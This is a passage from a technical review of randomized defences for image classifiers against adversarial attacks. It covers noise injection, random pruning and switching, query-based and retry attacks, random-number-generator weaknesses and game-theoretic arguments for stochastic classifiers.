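Later tests of this noise reached different results, largely because they used different amounts of it. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* kept the original noise levels and found that averaging the gradient ten times lowered accuracy about ten points more than ordinary PGD did, with diminishing returns after that. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* tested noise ten times weaker, because the original levels had cut the clean accuracy of its small network to about 60%.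 It reports that PGD succeeded on every image at a limit of 8/255. This result shows that weak noise offers no protection, but it is little evidence about the defence at full strength.

### Random pruning and the 2018 audit

Stochastic activation pruning can be applied to an already trained network. In *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) sample activations in each layer with probabilities proportional to their size, set the rest to zero, and scale up the sampled ones so that each activation keeps its average value. They justified the randomness with game theory. If the attacker and the defender play a game in which one's loss is the other's gain, the best strategy for each is generally random.

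On CIFAR-10, pruning lowered a 20-layer network's clean accuracy from 89.8% to 83.3%, but raised its accuracy from 56.4% to 72.7% when the attacker could change each pixel by two levels out of 256. Ordinary dropout gave no such benefit. Adding pruning to an adversarially trained network made little difference against small changes, but raised accuracy by about 8 percentage points against changes of 16 and 32 levels. Dhillon and colleagues averaged the attacker's gradient over draws, but the attack in their main tests took only one step.

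In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, the best-known audit of such claims, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-tested nine defences from a single 2018 conference. They attacked the pruning defence over many steps, averaging the gradient over ten random draws at each step. They also had to fix a numerical fault in which dividing by numbers close to zero made the gradients explode. Accuracy fell to 9% with perturbations limited to 0.015 (about 4/255) and to 0% with a limit of 0.031 (about 8/255).

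The audit also covered defences that transform the image at random before classifying it. One resizes the image and pads it with zeros. Its designers had reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack, which used a small fixed set of resizing patterns. They considered an attack on more patterns computationally impossible, but an attack that averaged over freshly sampled patterns reduced accuracy to 0%. Another set of defences, including one that rebuilds the image from patches of clean images, had previously kept over 60% accuracy on ImageNet but also fell to 0%.

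Seven of the nine defences relied on giving the attacker misleading gradients. The audit's attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. Adversarial training, also among the nine, uses no randomness in the finished network. It kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 0.031.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as successful only if the network gave a wrong answer ten times out of ten, so that an attacker couldn't succeed just by retrying until one random draw went wrong. Even under this rule, the pruned network's accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.031 was below 10%, and the resizing defence's accuracy was still 0%.

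### Learned noise with adversarial training

Parametric Noise Injection is harder to judge because it combines noise with adversarial training. By default it adds noise to the weights, with a scale learned for each layer. Rakin and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with seven steps of PGD at 8/255, using one noise draw per gradient step. They also attacked each trained network with its noise switched off. The table gives robust accuracy for five of their seven network sizes.

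| Network | Adversarial training, no noise | Learned noise, on | Learned noise, off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 layers | 39.1% | 45.9% | 31.6% |
| 32 layers | 42.1% | 43.5% | 35.3% |
| 44 layers | 40.8% | 48.5% | 39.6% |
| 56 layers | 40.1% | 46.3% | 41.6% |
| 20 layers, four times as wide | 46.1% | 49.1% | 43.8% |

All seven networks did better than adversarial training alone with the noise on, but six did worse with it off. So training with noise mostly hadn't made the weights themselves more robust. Either the noise gave real protection during use, or it spoiled the gradients that the attack followed.

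Rakin and colleagues argued that their defence gave real protection, for two reasons. First, it showed none of the signs of misleading gradients listed in the 2018 audit. Second, they expected that many PGD steps would eventually defeat a defence that relied on noisy gradients, but when they raised the number of steps to 100, accuracy stopped falling after about 40 and stayed above that of adversarial training.

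The second argument is weak because a search can plateau even when a better attack exists. With a fixed step size, a search that follows noisy gradients stops improving once the errors in its steps cancel its progress, and running it longer does not help. Checking for a better attack requires reducing the noise in the gradient.

Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, did so on ImageNet. They trained networks with and without the noise, both using a faster form of adversarial training, and attacked them with ten steps of PGD from five starting points. They averaged each gradient over 25 draws of the noise for the ResNet-50 networks, which were trained on 100 classes, and over 5 for DeiT-S, a vision transformer with all 1,000 classes. The table shows the default form of the defence, with one learned noise scale per layer.

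| Network and limit | No noise, PGD | Noise, PGD | Noise, PGD with averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 2/255 | 65.4% | 70.3% | 62.7% |
| ResNet-50, 4/255 | 50.9% | 60.6% | 44.5% |
| DeiT-S, 2/255 | 42.3% | 44.8% | 40.6% |
| DeiT-S, 4/255 | 27.2% | 31.1% | 25.9% |

The noise seems to raise accuracy by up to ten points under ordinary PGD, but it lowers accuracy by one to six points when PGD uses averaged gradients. Popovic and colleagues tested noise on weights or activations, with separate scales for channels or single elements. In all 16 comparisons, the noisy network was less robust to averaged-gradient PGD than the network without noise.

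Noise may make an adversarially trained network less robust because, as suggested earlier, it weakens the attack used in training. The clean accuracies fit this explanation. Trained at a limit of 4/255, the ResNet-50 with noise classified 82.0% of unaltered images correctly, and the one without noise 78.1%. The noiseless network trained at the smaller limit of 2/255 scored 82.9%. With its higher clean accuracy and lower robustness, the noisy network resembles one trained against a weaker attack.

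The retest used new networks on a different dataset, so it does not give a corrected score for the original CIFAR-10 networks. It does show that the list of warning signs is insufficient. Popovic and colleagues cite eight papers that used the list as a test. They recommend adding averaged gradients to it, but caution that even the expanded list may miss some cases.

### Switching between trained blocks

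Most of these defences add randomness to one underlying network. Hierarchical random switching, proposed in *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching*, instead splits a network into blocks and keeps several versions of each block, with different weights. At every run, it randomly picks one version of each block, so there is no single underlying network. With two blocks and 30 versions of each, there are 900 possible paths. Training goes block by block, so that each path works as a full classifier.

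Switching between paths lowers clean accuracy very little. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network scored 79.2% and the one with 900 paths scored 78.7%. With perturbations limited to 8/255, ordinary PGD succeeded on 51.1% of images against the switching network, and PGD with a different loss succeeded on 54.5%. Both attacks succeeded on every image against random pruning, dropout and weak Gaussian noise. Averaging the gradient over ten draws improved the attack only slightly. The comparison involved no adversarial training, so the whole difference comes from the switching.

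The paper also reports results for an attack that switches the randomness off while preparing the image. Against noise, dropout and pruning, this worked about as well as averaging and needed a tenth of the gradient computations. All the draws of such a network lie close to the version without randomness, so an image that fools that version fools most of the draws. Against the switching network, fixing one path worked worse than taking a new path at each step, because the paths came from separate training runs and had different weak points.

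The defence may be weaker than it looks, for two reasons. First, the attacks were targeted, so each had to produce one particular wrong label. An image counted as defended even if the network gave it a different wrong label, so the 49% of images that resisted PGD is not a robust accuracy. Second, the stated step size of 0.1 is larger than the full range of 0.063 within which a limit of 8/255 lets a pixel move. If both numbers refer to the same scale, each step pushed every pixel to one end of its range based only on the latest gradient, overwriting the changes from earlier steps. This seriously weakens the attack when the gradient varies a lot from path to path.

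Switching more blocks also lowered the second attack's success rate. With five versions per block, the rate was 85.5% for one block, 81.2% for two and 65.9% for three. However, the third block lowered clean accuracy by almost four points.

### Where should the noise go?

*Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* compared several positions for the noise under the same attacks. Adding noise to the input image of an ordinary network was the weakest defence. It restored accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 85% when the attacker did not know about the noise. Very different disturbances, such as Gaussian noise and image compression, did equally well when they changed the image by the same amount. An attacker who optimised the adversarial change over many noisy runs could reduce accuracy to 0%, while one who used a single run left it at about 40% or more, so an attack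 is much stronger when the attacker samples the noise as thoroughly as the defender does.

Training with the noise improved robustness. Under Carlini and Wagner's attack, networks with noise before every convolution were more robust than those with noise before only the first layer or only the inner ones. Noise on activations also worked better than noise on weights. Weights are fewer and typically smaller than activations, so less noise can be added to them before accuracy suffers. Rakin and colleagues found the opposite, with 45.9% accuracy under attack for noise on weights and 43.8% for noise on activations, but they computed each gradient from a single draw of the noise. When Popovic and colleagues averaged gradients over multiple draws, both versions did worse than the network without noise, so it hardly matters which of the two is better.

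Random Self-Ensemble combined with adversarial training gave the most favourable result in the comparison. On CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers, it resisted both Carlini and Wagner's attack and PGD better than adversarial training alone. It also did better than Parametric Noise Injection in most cases. The attacks averaged their gradients, and some PGD runs took 1,000 steps.

This seems to contradict the ImageNet results, but here the designers set the noise scale by hand. When they let training choose it, as Parametric Noise Injection does, the scale usually became too small and the network was much less robust. Fixed noise of a reasonable size may therefore improve robustness more than learned noise.

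The evidence for that is still limited. Averaging more draws brought diminishing returns, which shows that this attack had nearly reached its limit, but a better attack might work better, as the improved attack of Sitawarin and colleagues did against random transformations. The comparison also lacks an attack on the combined network with its noise switched off.

### Noise that training is rewarded for keeping

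Some later defences dropped adversarial training and rewarded the network for staying noisy. The simple stochastic network of Yu and colleagues, whose training rewards entropy, kept 74.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against the one-step FGSM attack at a perturbation size of 8/255. Eustratiadis and colleagues quote that figure in their comparison but give no PGD score for the network. One-step attacks had also made random pruning look useful. Popovic and colleagues cite Yang and colleagues, who maximise the variance of the features, among those who rely on the list of warning signs.

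Eustratiadis and colleagues reported more. Their defence adds correlated noise just before the final linear layer, so it is the closest in form to an appended random input. They attacked an 18-layer network with ten steps of PGD at 8/255 and averaged the gradients over 50 draws, having found that the attack stopped improving at about 40.

| Version | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
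| No defence | 93.3% | 3.9% |
| Independent noise | 93.1% | 55.9% |
| Correlated noise | 93.2% | 71.4% |
| Correlated noise, single-draw gradients in the attack | 93.2% | 75.1% |
| Correlated noise, scores averaged over ten draws | 93.2% | 68.8% |
| Noise learned after the rest of the network | 93.1% | 41.6% |
| Correlated noise with adversarial training | 88.1% | 70.4% |

The fifth row averages the raw scores over ten draws of the noise. Because the noise has mean zero and enters a linear layer, averaging over more draws brings the scores closer to those of the same network without noise. Ten draws already remove most of the noise, yet accuracy under attack fell by less than three points. If 68.8% is right, a nearly deterministic network that was never trained on adversarial examples is far more robust than the average adversarially trained network on RobustBench, which scores 53%.

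A failed attack is the more likely explanation. When training rewards noise, the network can enlarge its scores, as described earlier, and very large scores can make the gradient of the loss almost vanish. If that happened here, averaging over draws could not have helped, because the gradient would be uninformative in every draw.

The paper's results contain other signs of failure. A PGD attack with 100 random restarts left 73.2% accuracy at a limit of 1/255 and 71.2% at 8/255, so allowing a change eight times larger lowered accuracy by only two points. The Square attack, which uses no gradients, left 49.0% at 8/255. An attack that uses less information about the network should not do better, and this is one of the warning signs on the 2018 list. Eustratiadis and colleagues checked for this sign by comparing PGD with an attack that changes a few pixels. That attack was weaker than PGD, so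 they concluded that their defence passed.

Two years later, Eustratiadis and colleagues classed defences that benefit from a noisy or rugged loss as a form of gradient obfuscation. Their smoothing attack, described earlier, cut the accuracy of this defence to 37.6%. That is well above the undefended network's 3.9% but below the 47% that plain adversarial training kept in the 2018 audit. It is unknown how much of the 37.6% would survive a better attack.

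### Controls for a fair test

Finding out what noise adds requires comparing several versions of the same network, each under the strongest possible attack on that version.

| What to attack | How to attack it | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| The same design, trained the same way without noise | Exact gradients, many steps | What the architecture and adversarial training provide |
| The noisy network, one draw per decision | Averaged gradients, with more draws until accuracy stops falling | The robustness of single-draw decisions |
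| The noisy network, averaged over many draws | The same | The part that a deterministic function could provide |
| The noisy network with its noise off | Exact gradients, then the same images on the noisy network | Whether the noise only disturbs the search |

Suppose that, under attack, the network without noise classifies 50% of images correctly and the noisy network, using one random draw per decision, classifies 55% correctly. If the averaged classifier also gets 55%, the noise has helped to produce a better function, but the randomness of each decision adds nothing. If the averaged classifier gets only 50%, the five-point gain comes from the attacker not knowing the draw. If attack images prepared with the noise off reduce the noisy network's accuracy to 45%, the original 55% was an overestimate.

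The comparison between the first two rows of the table is decisive, and it was enough to overturn the claim for Parametric Noise Injection. Switching the noise off takes less computation but is less conclusive, because a network that does badly without noise might still be robust with it. The weights have adapted to the noise, and nonlinear layers make the averaged classifier different from the network without noise.

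Equally strong attacks on two networks can require different amounts of computation. Popovic and colleagues used up to 1,250 gradients per image to attack the noisy ResNet-50 and 50 to attack the plain one. The comparison is fair because the plain network's gradient is exact and needs no averaging. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* makes the general point that a defence is not more robust just because attacking it takes ten seconds rather than one.

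An attack's measured success rate also depends on how successes are counted. If the network mislabels an altered image in 30% of draws, as in the earlier example, an attacker who runs the image ten times and counts any error as a success will succeed 97% of the time. If all ten answers must be wrong, the attack will almost never succeed. When the network makes each decision from a single draw, the fair measure is the average share of correct draws, computed on new draws not used in the attack.

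### Test suites and leaderboards

Standard tools do not supply these controls automatically. RobustBench excludes random classifiers, so none of the defences above has a comparable entry there. AutoAttack, the set of attacks RobustBench uses, has a separate version for random classifiers. That version runs two gradient attacks, each averaging over 20 draws, and leaves out the Square attack.

Both choices can make a defence look stronger than it is. Twenty draws are not always enough, since *DRIFT* was still losing accuracy between 10 and 20 draws per step. The Square attack also found errors in the network of Eustratiadis and colleagues that averaged PGD had missed. An AutoAttack score for a random classifier therefore means little unless the evaluators say which version they ran, and even the right version is only a starting point for an adaptive attack.

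### Recent defences and the appended random input

The early scores are now mainly of historical interest. In the 2018 audit, the best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at about 8/255 was 47%, while the most robust deterministic network on RobustBench now reaches 75%. Of the random defences above tested with averaged-gradient PGD at that limit, the best scored 71.4%, and it later fell to 37.6%. To be worth adding, noise would have to improve on deterministic networks as robust as the one on RobustBench.

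Recent papers have mostly proposed new defences. *DRIFT*, from 2025, protects a classifier by filtering the image. With perturbations of up to 4/255 and 40 attack steps, it kept more than 50% accuracy against both adaptive PGD and AutoAttack on two of the four networks tested. JPEG compression and an older defence that applies random transformations fell below 10% on the same two. But DRIFT's accuracy at 8/255 had not levelled off as the number of random draws increased, so its final robustness is uncertain.

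In *Faults That Fortify*, Omidi, Tahmasivand and colleagues (2026) lower the voltage of the graphics processor during training, which causes small random errors in its arithmetic. The finished network runs at normal voltage and is deterministic, so an attacker can compute its gradients exactly. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks trained this way resisted 100-step PGD better than networks trained at normal voltage, with and without adversarial training. The gain was noticeably smaller for the deepest network. If the gain holds against stronger attacks, it will come from noise during training rather than from the attacker's ignorance of a random draw.

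No published study appears to have tested a classifier with an appended random input under an adaptive attack on a standard image benchmark. Eustratiadis and colleagues proposed a defence that is mathematically equivalent to appending a random input at the last layer, but noise added there cannot bend the boundary between two classes, and the defence did badly under their later attack. Addepalli and colleagues' adversarially trained classifier comes closer in one respect, because one version has a nonlinear layer after the noise. However, the noise scale depends on the image. The main version of this classifier was only about one point more robust on CIFAR-10 than the best deterministic network in that study.

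The epinet has an appended random input with nonlinear layers after it, but Osband and colleagues designed it to express uncertainty rather than to resist attacks. Much of its output comes from an ordinary base network, which has no protection of its own. A sensible first test would be to attack the base network with exact gradients and count how many draws of the random input still give the correct label.

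## What happens when attackers can only send queries, or can keep trying?

An attacker who cannot see a network's weights has to learn about it from its outputs. Most query-only attacks change an image slightly, compare the new scores with the old ones, and keep the change if the correct class's score has dropped. Randomness hinders these attackers more than white-box ones because the old and new scores come from different draws of the random input, so the difference between them may be mostly noise.

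### Small differences drown in noise

As before, a(x) is the margin without noise, here measured against the strongest rival class. A random-search attack such as Square tries a change u and keeps it if

a(x + u) − a(x) < 0.

Other attacks, such as NES (natural evolution strategies), estimate the gradient. They try many random directions u with a small step μ and average the values of

u · (a(x + μu) − a(x)) / μ.

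Suppose a change to the input lowers the true margin by 0.01, and the noise in each answer has a standard deviation of 0.05. The difference between two answers then has a standard deviation of 0.071, and the attacker sees the wrong sign 44% of the time. Averaging repeated answers can reduce this error rate to 5%, but that takes about 135 answers at each of the two points, or 270 queries for one step. Doubling the noise quadruples the number of queries, because the number grows with the square of the noise-to-signal ratio.

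A white-box attacker can compute both answers with the same r, which cancels any noise that is simply added to the scores. One backward pass also gives the attacker the slope for every pixel.

A query-only attacker can strengthen the signal by taking larger steps. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, studied a defence that adds Gaussian noise of size ν to every submitted image. For attacks that estimate gradients, they derived a bound on the number of queries that grows as

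(ν/μ + 0.71)².

Raising ν/μ from 1 to 10 therefore multiplies the bound by 39. This is an upper bound on what the attacker needs, so a more efficient attack may exist.

When the attacker's steps were as large as the noise (both 0.01), NES failed on almost no CIFAR-10 images. Qin and colleagues therefore think that *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (Byun, Go and Kim, 2021) overestimated the effect of small noise when it reported that such noise neutralises most query attacks. Larger steps can also weaken the attack, because they measure the slope less accurately. On ImageNet, increasing the step from 0.01 to 0.05 raised the failure rate of NES from 5.1% to 22.8%.

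### Noise at intermediate layers

The randomized feature defense adds Gaussian noise to the activations of an already trained network. Like Random Self-Ensemble, it amounts to appending a random input with fixed weights, so it is the most similar well-tested defense to an appended r in this setting. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Nguyen, Lao and colleagues, 2023) analyses how often it misleads an attacker.

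They treat the network as linear near the image. Let μ now be the variance of the attacker's random change to each pixel and ν the variance of the noise on each activation. The attacker's change moves the margin by a random amount with standard deviation √μ · ‖∇ₓa‖. The noise in the two answers moves their difference by √(2ν) · ‖∇ₕa‖, where ∇ₕ is the slope with respect to the noisy activations. For two independent Gaussian quantities like these, the probability that the attacker sees the wrong sign is

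(1/π) · arctan( √(2ν/μ) · ‖∇ₕa‖ / ‖∇ₓa‖ ).

The attacker is wrong 25% of the time if the two standard deviations are equal, 40% of the time if the noise is three times as large, and never more than 50% of the time. The ratio of slopes differs between layers, and Nguyen and colleagues expect noise in deeper layers to mislead attackers more often than input noise that reduces clean accuracy by the same amount.

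The analysis also assumes that the average output with noise equals the output without it. If so, every adversarial example of the original network also fools the averaged classifier, and the noise only makes these examples harder to find.

The table gives robust accuracy under the Square attack with 10,000 queries per image, on 1,000 images from each dataset. ViT is a vision transformer. Nguyen and colleagues set the noise so that both defences lost about the same clean accuracy, between one and three points.

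| Dataset and network | No noise | Noise on the input | Noise on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 0.0% | 17.8% | 22.2% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.2% | 39.8% | 41.5% |
| ImageNet, ViT | 0.0% | 60.9% | 62.9% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | 0.1% | 27.1% | 58.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 0.1% | 48.8% | 52.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT | 0.0% | 61.2% | 62.7% |

Noise on activations did better than noise on the input in every row, though usually by only a few points. Adding noise brought large gains for such a small loss of clean accuracy, but this attack did not average the network's answers over repeated queries. When the attacker used the same 10,000 queries for fewer steps and averaged ten answers at each step, the CIFAR-10 VGG19 kept only 23.1% with noise on activations and 3.2% with noise on the input.

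The protection also depends on how much the attacker can change each pixel. Against 1,000 queries of SignHunt, an attack that estimates only the signs of the gradient, the same network kept 43% accuracy when each pixel could change by up to 0.05 of its range, but only 8% when the limit was 0.1.

Averaging answers does not always help an attacker with limited queries. Qin and colleagues tested attacks against input noise with a budget of 10,000 queries. Averaging ten answers reduced the Square attack's failure rate on CIFAR-10 from 30% to 12%, but slightly raised the NES attack's failure rate on ImageNet, from 76% to 78%, probably because NES could take fewer steps.

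### Noise on the output

Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, compared adding noise at different positions in one 18-layer CIFAR-10 network. They also proposed multiplying all the class scores by a single random number, drawn from a range such as 0.5 to 10. The last two columns show how often the Square attack succeeded within 1,000 steps when it used one answer per step or the average of ten. Without a defence, the calibration error (ECE) was 0.027.

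| What is random | Clean accuracy lost | ECE | Success, one answer | Success, ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input, noise of 0.01 | 0.8 points | 0.030 | 57% | 83% |
| Input, noise of 0.02 | 3.4 points | 0.045 | 57% | 74% |
| Activations | 0.6 points | 0.027 | 59% | 72% |
| Class scores, added noise | 0.4 points | 0.026 | 57% | 70% |
| Class scores, multiplied by 0.5 to 10 | none | 0.040 | 40% | 55% |
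| Class scores, multiplied by 0.5 to 1,000 | none | 0.045 | 36% | 43% |

Noise added to the class scores worked about as well as noise inside the network. A random input appended at the last layer might therefore slow down query-only attackers, though it cannot move a two-class boundary and does little against white-box attackers.

Random scaling looks best in the table, but averaging is probably not the best attack on it. If z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the three highest scores, the ratio

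(z₁ − z₂) / (z₁ − z₃)

does not depend on the random multiplier, and it falls to zero as the two leading classes draw level. An attacker who receives the scores with enough digits could minimise this ratio without averaging anything. Scaling also never changes the label, so it offers no protection against attacks that use only labels.

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that misleads attackers without using randomness. It adjusts the returned probabilities so that following them leads the attacker in a poor direction, while the predicted label stays the same. With 1,000 queries on CIFAR-10, the Square attack succeeded on 31% of images against this defence, compared with 47% against random scaling, 64% against output noise and 81% against input noise. However, the defence distorts the confidence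 scores. On ImageNet, the absolute changes to the probabilities added up to 0.58 per image on average, compared with 0.11 for input noise. A service that wants to offer reliable confidence scores can hardly use this defence.

Some services return only labels, which are all the SignFlip attack needs. Nguyen and colleagues tested SignFlip on the CIFAR-10 VGG19. Accuracy under attack was 6% without a defence, 77% with noise on activations and 86% with noise on the input. However, SignFlip was not designed for classifiers whose labels for the same input vary. Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021), in *PopSkipJump*, adapted a label-only attack to such classifiers by using more queries when there is more noise. They found that existing randomised defences offered "almost no extra robustness" against it.

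### Adversarial examples from a substitute network

Attackers can avoid most queries by training a substitute network on similar data. They use the substitute's exact gradients to compute adversarial examples, then submit the finished images to the target. Other networks often misclassify the same images. The target's noise doesn't affect the search for these images, because the attacker never compares the target's outputs. The noise can only change how the target classifies the finished image, which is likely when the image lies close to a decision boundary and unlikely when the attacker has pushed it well past one.

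*On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (Sharad, Truong and colleagues, 2018) tested three defences that randomly alter the image before classification. The defences helped against attackers who knew the network but not the defence, and so in effect used the undefended network as a substitute for the defended one. Attackers who also knew the defence defeated all three, although they needed more steps or larger changes to the image when the defence used more randomness.

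Adversarial examples made on a close enough substitute network can work as well as a direct attack on the target. *QShield* (2026) studies networks that combine ordinary layers with quantum circuits, some of them randomised. It reports that averaged-gradient attacks on the randomised networks left a robust accuracy of 8.1–12.2% on MNIST, while examples transferred from deterministic variants of the same networks left 5.9–10.7%. An attacker who can only send queries would rarely have such a close copy, but would have one if the defender had added noise to a publicly available network.

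Liu and Wei regard even the averaged-gradient attack as a transfer attack, from one set of random draws to another. Qin et al. and Nguyen et al. leave substitute networks to future work, so their results do not show that noise protects a deployed service against every attacker who lacks the weights.

### Attackers who keep trying

Some attackers need only one success. A spammer may not mind if a filter blocks the same picture 49 times and lets it through once. Suppose an altered image fools 5% of draws. If the classifier decides from a single draw, 50 attempts succeed at least once with probability

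1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 0.92.

Lucas and colleagues call this the "nag factor", after children who repeat a request until their parents give in. The attacker doesn't have to improve the image between attempts and only needs to see the predicted label.

A classifier that draws new random numbers for each query is, on average, as accurate on the first attempt as a version that uses the same random numbers every time. If 100 different images each fool the classifier on 5% of random draws, the fixed version gets about 5 of them wrong, however often the attacker resubmits them. The random version also gets about 5 wrong at first, but after 50 attempts per image it has failed at least once on about 92. This comparison assumes that the attacker resubmits identical images. An attacker can also retry against a fixed classifier by altering the image differently each time.

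Lucas and colleagues demonstrated the effect with randomised smoothing on CIFAR-10 test images. As the number of attempts grew, the fixed version's accuracy stayed constant, while the share of images that the random version labelled correctly on every attempt fell. That share fell below the fixed version's accuracy even when each decision was a vote over 100 noisy copies.

Retries probably also explain why input noise helped so little with single-draw decisions in *Random transformations to improve mitigation of query-based black-box attacks* (Ali, Azad and colleagues, 2025). They attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with up to 10,000 steps of Square, averaging 50 answers at each step. Robust accuracy was 36.1% without noise, 37.4% with input noise and single-draw decisions, and 46.1% when the classifier combined many draws. The attack checks for an error after every step, so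 with single-draw decisions it has thousands of chances to hit a draw that the network misclassifies. Combining draws removes most of that randomness. The ten-point gain over no noise is substantial, given that the attacker could use 500,000 queries per image.

### Why randomness makes evaluation harder

Noise also disrupts attacks that use no gradients, so the failure of such attacks against a random classifier is weak evidence that the classifier is robust. Lucas and colleagues add that evaluators often have to design a new attack for each kind of randomness. They recommend that anyone who proposes a random defence also test a version with fixed random numbers.

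Their experiment with purification, the defence that Liu and Wei also tested, shows why this is useful. Robust accuracy was 67% when the defence always used the same noise, 83% when it alternated between two fixed noise patterns, and 88% when it used fresh noise each time. Two fixed patterns should be only slightly harder to attack than one, since an attacker can optimise against both together. The 16-point increase from one pattern to two suggests that changing the noise disrupted the attack more than it protected the classifier.

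Fixed random numbers also allow a direct grid search for errors, which makes little sense if the answer at each point changes from run to run. Lucas and colleagues test a grid of points in a slice of the input space with one to six dimensions. They tried this on an older deterministic defence known to give misleading gradients. The grid found 95% of the vulnerable images that any of their methods found, while a single run of PGD found 63%. On an undefended network, PGD found 92%.

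### Can a service prevent retries?

A service can limit the number of attempts. Sharad and colleagues assume such a limit in their formal model, where the attacker can submit only one altered version of each original image. A real service has to enforce the limit, for example by rejecting queries that closely resemble earlier ones. This requires storing past queries and can block legitimate users who submit successive frames of a video. Qin and colleagues point out that an attacker can spread similar queries over a long period, which forces the service to keep a long history. Ali and colleagues cite a 2023 attack that evades such detectors by choosing queries unlikely to trigger them. Even a strict limit leaves some risk, since an attacker with a 5% chance of success per attempt has a 23% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts.

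The service could also compute r from the image and a secret key, so that resubmitting the same image always gives the same answer. But if changing one pixel by one level produces a new r, an attacker can get fresh attempts by submitting near-copies. The service could round the pixel values before computing r, so that most near-copies share the same r. The noise then largely cancels when a query-only attacker compares two similar images, and the attacker can again measure small differences. Repeating a query would also no longer show users any disagreement, so the service would have to run several draws itself and report how much they disagree.

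The most direct defense against repeated attempts is to take a majority vote over many draws of the random input. With 101 draws, an image that fools the network on 5% of draws almost never fools the vote, but one that fools it on 55% of draws fools the vote about 84% of the time. Voting therefore helps an attacker whose images fool the network on more than half of draws. If the service also returns average scores, the attacker needs fewer queries to average out the randomness. In the earlier example, one or two queries at each point would replace 135. Returning only the winning label avoids this but withholds the confidence estimate.

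As the number of draws grows, the vote approaches a deterministic function, and a theorem covers the case where the draws are fixed in advance. As voting protects better against retries, the service gains less from keeping the random numbers secret.

### Who controls the random numbers?

All of this assumes that the attacker can neither learn nor influence r. Computers usually produce random numbers with a pseudorandom generator, a deterministic procedure that starts from a number called the seed. Anyone who knows the seed and the procedure can reproduce the sequence. Researchers often fix the seed to make experiments repeatable. If the deployed code resets the seed to that fixed value before every prediction, r never changes and the classifier is deterministic.

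The harm from a leaked seed depends on how many random draws the classifier combines. In the earlier comparison by Lucas and colleagues, randomised smoothing with five or more noisy copies per decision was barely weaker when the noise was fixed and the attackers knew it. But revealing the random numbers used in purification helped Liu and Wei's attacks a great deal.

A secret seed may not be enough if the random number generator is predictable. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) explain in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* that an attacker who sees some of a generator's output may be able to work out its internal state and predict the rest. PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, uses a generator based on a cipher that was deliberately weakened for speed. Working out the state from a classifier's labels or rounded scores would be much harder than from the raw random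 numbers, but such generators are not designed to prevent it.

An attacker might also tamper with the random number generator, for example through a cloud provider or a software library. Dahiya and colleagues tested this on randomised smoothing, which can certify a radius around an image within which the label should not change. They altered a generator so that the noise was no longer properly Gaussian, changing at most one bit in every 64. In the most effective version, the certified radius more than doubled for 18% of the images compared, and in one case it was 81 times too large. A user would then trust predictions that small changes could overturn. NIST's standard randomness tests, run with default settings, did not detect the tampering.

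Similar tampering could affect a classifier with an appended r. If the altered numbers vary too little, predictions from different draws of r agree too often, and the classifier looks more certain than it should. Tests of the raw bits may miss this, so checking the distribution of r is also sensible.

To make r hard to predict, the defence could use a cryptographic generator. This would add almost nothing to the running time, because a random input of 64 numbers takes only about 500 bytes per draw. Defences that add noise to every activation need far more random numbers, which makes a fast but predictable generator more tempting.

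## What can be proved about the robustness of stochastic classifiers?

A failed attack does not rule out a better one, but a proof covers every attack within the size limit. Game theory can show when choosing randomly between classifiers works better than using a fixed one. A certificate gives a distance within which no change to the image can alter the decision.

### A game that randomness can win

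Suppose two classifiers both label an image correctly. An allowed change δ₁ fools only the first classifier, δ₂ fools only the second, and no allowed change fools both. If the defender always uses the same classifier, the attacker can submit the image with the change that fools it and succeed every time. If the defender instead picks one of the two classifiers at random, with equal probability, after the attacker has submitted the image, either change succeeds only half the time.

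The worst-case error of a stochastic classifier on an image x is

max over δ in S of P_r( f(x + δ, r) gives a wrong label ),

where P_r is the probability over draws. In the example it is 0.5. This measure, like all the game-theoretic results below, assumes an oblivious adversary.

The benefit also depends on making each decision from a single draw. For example, an attacker might be able to fool any two of three equally likely classifiers with one change, but not all three. A single draw is then wrong two-thirds of the time, while a majority vote over many draws is always wrong. If the attacker can fool only one classifier at a time, a single draw is wrong a third of the time and the vote is always right. In both cases the vote is a fixed function, so it no longer matters whether the draw is secret.

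### A mixture that beats any single classifier

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters*, proved a general version for problems with two classes. In their game, the defender picks a classifier, and the attacker, who knows it, picks a change for every image. The attacker scores the share of images that the classifier gets wrong, minus λ times the share of images altered. The price λ lies between 0 and 1 and represents the cost of an attack or the risk of detection. (Another version of the game charges for the length of each change.)

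If both players are deterministic, this game has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of choices that neither side would want to change. The best attack moves each correctly classified image within reach of the decision boundary just across it. The defender's best reply is to swap the labels in the band around the boundary, but then a different attack becomes best. Adversarial training against one attack therefore always leaves the classifier vulnerable to another.

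Pinot and colleagues then let the defender mix the two classifiers. The mixture uses the original classifier h₁ with probability α and the reply h₂ with probability 1 − α. If α is larger than both λ and 1 − λ, the attacker's best score against the mixture is strictly lower than against h₁ alone. The reason is easiest to see when h₂ differs from h₁ only inside the band:

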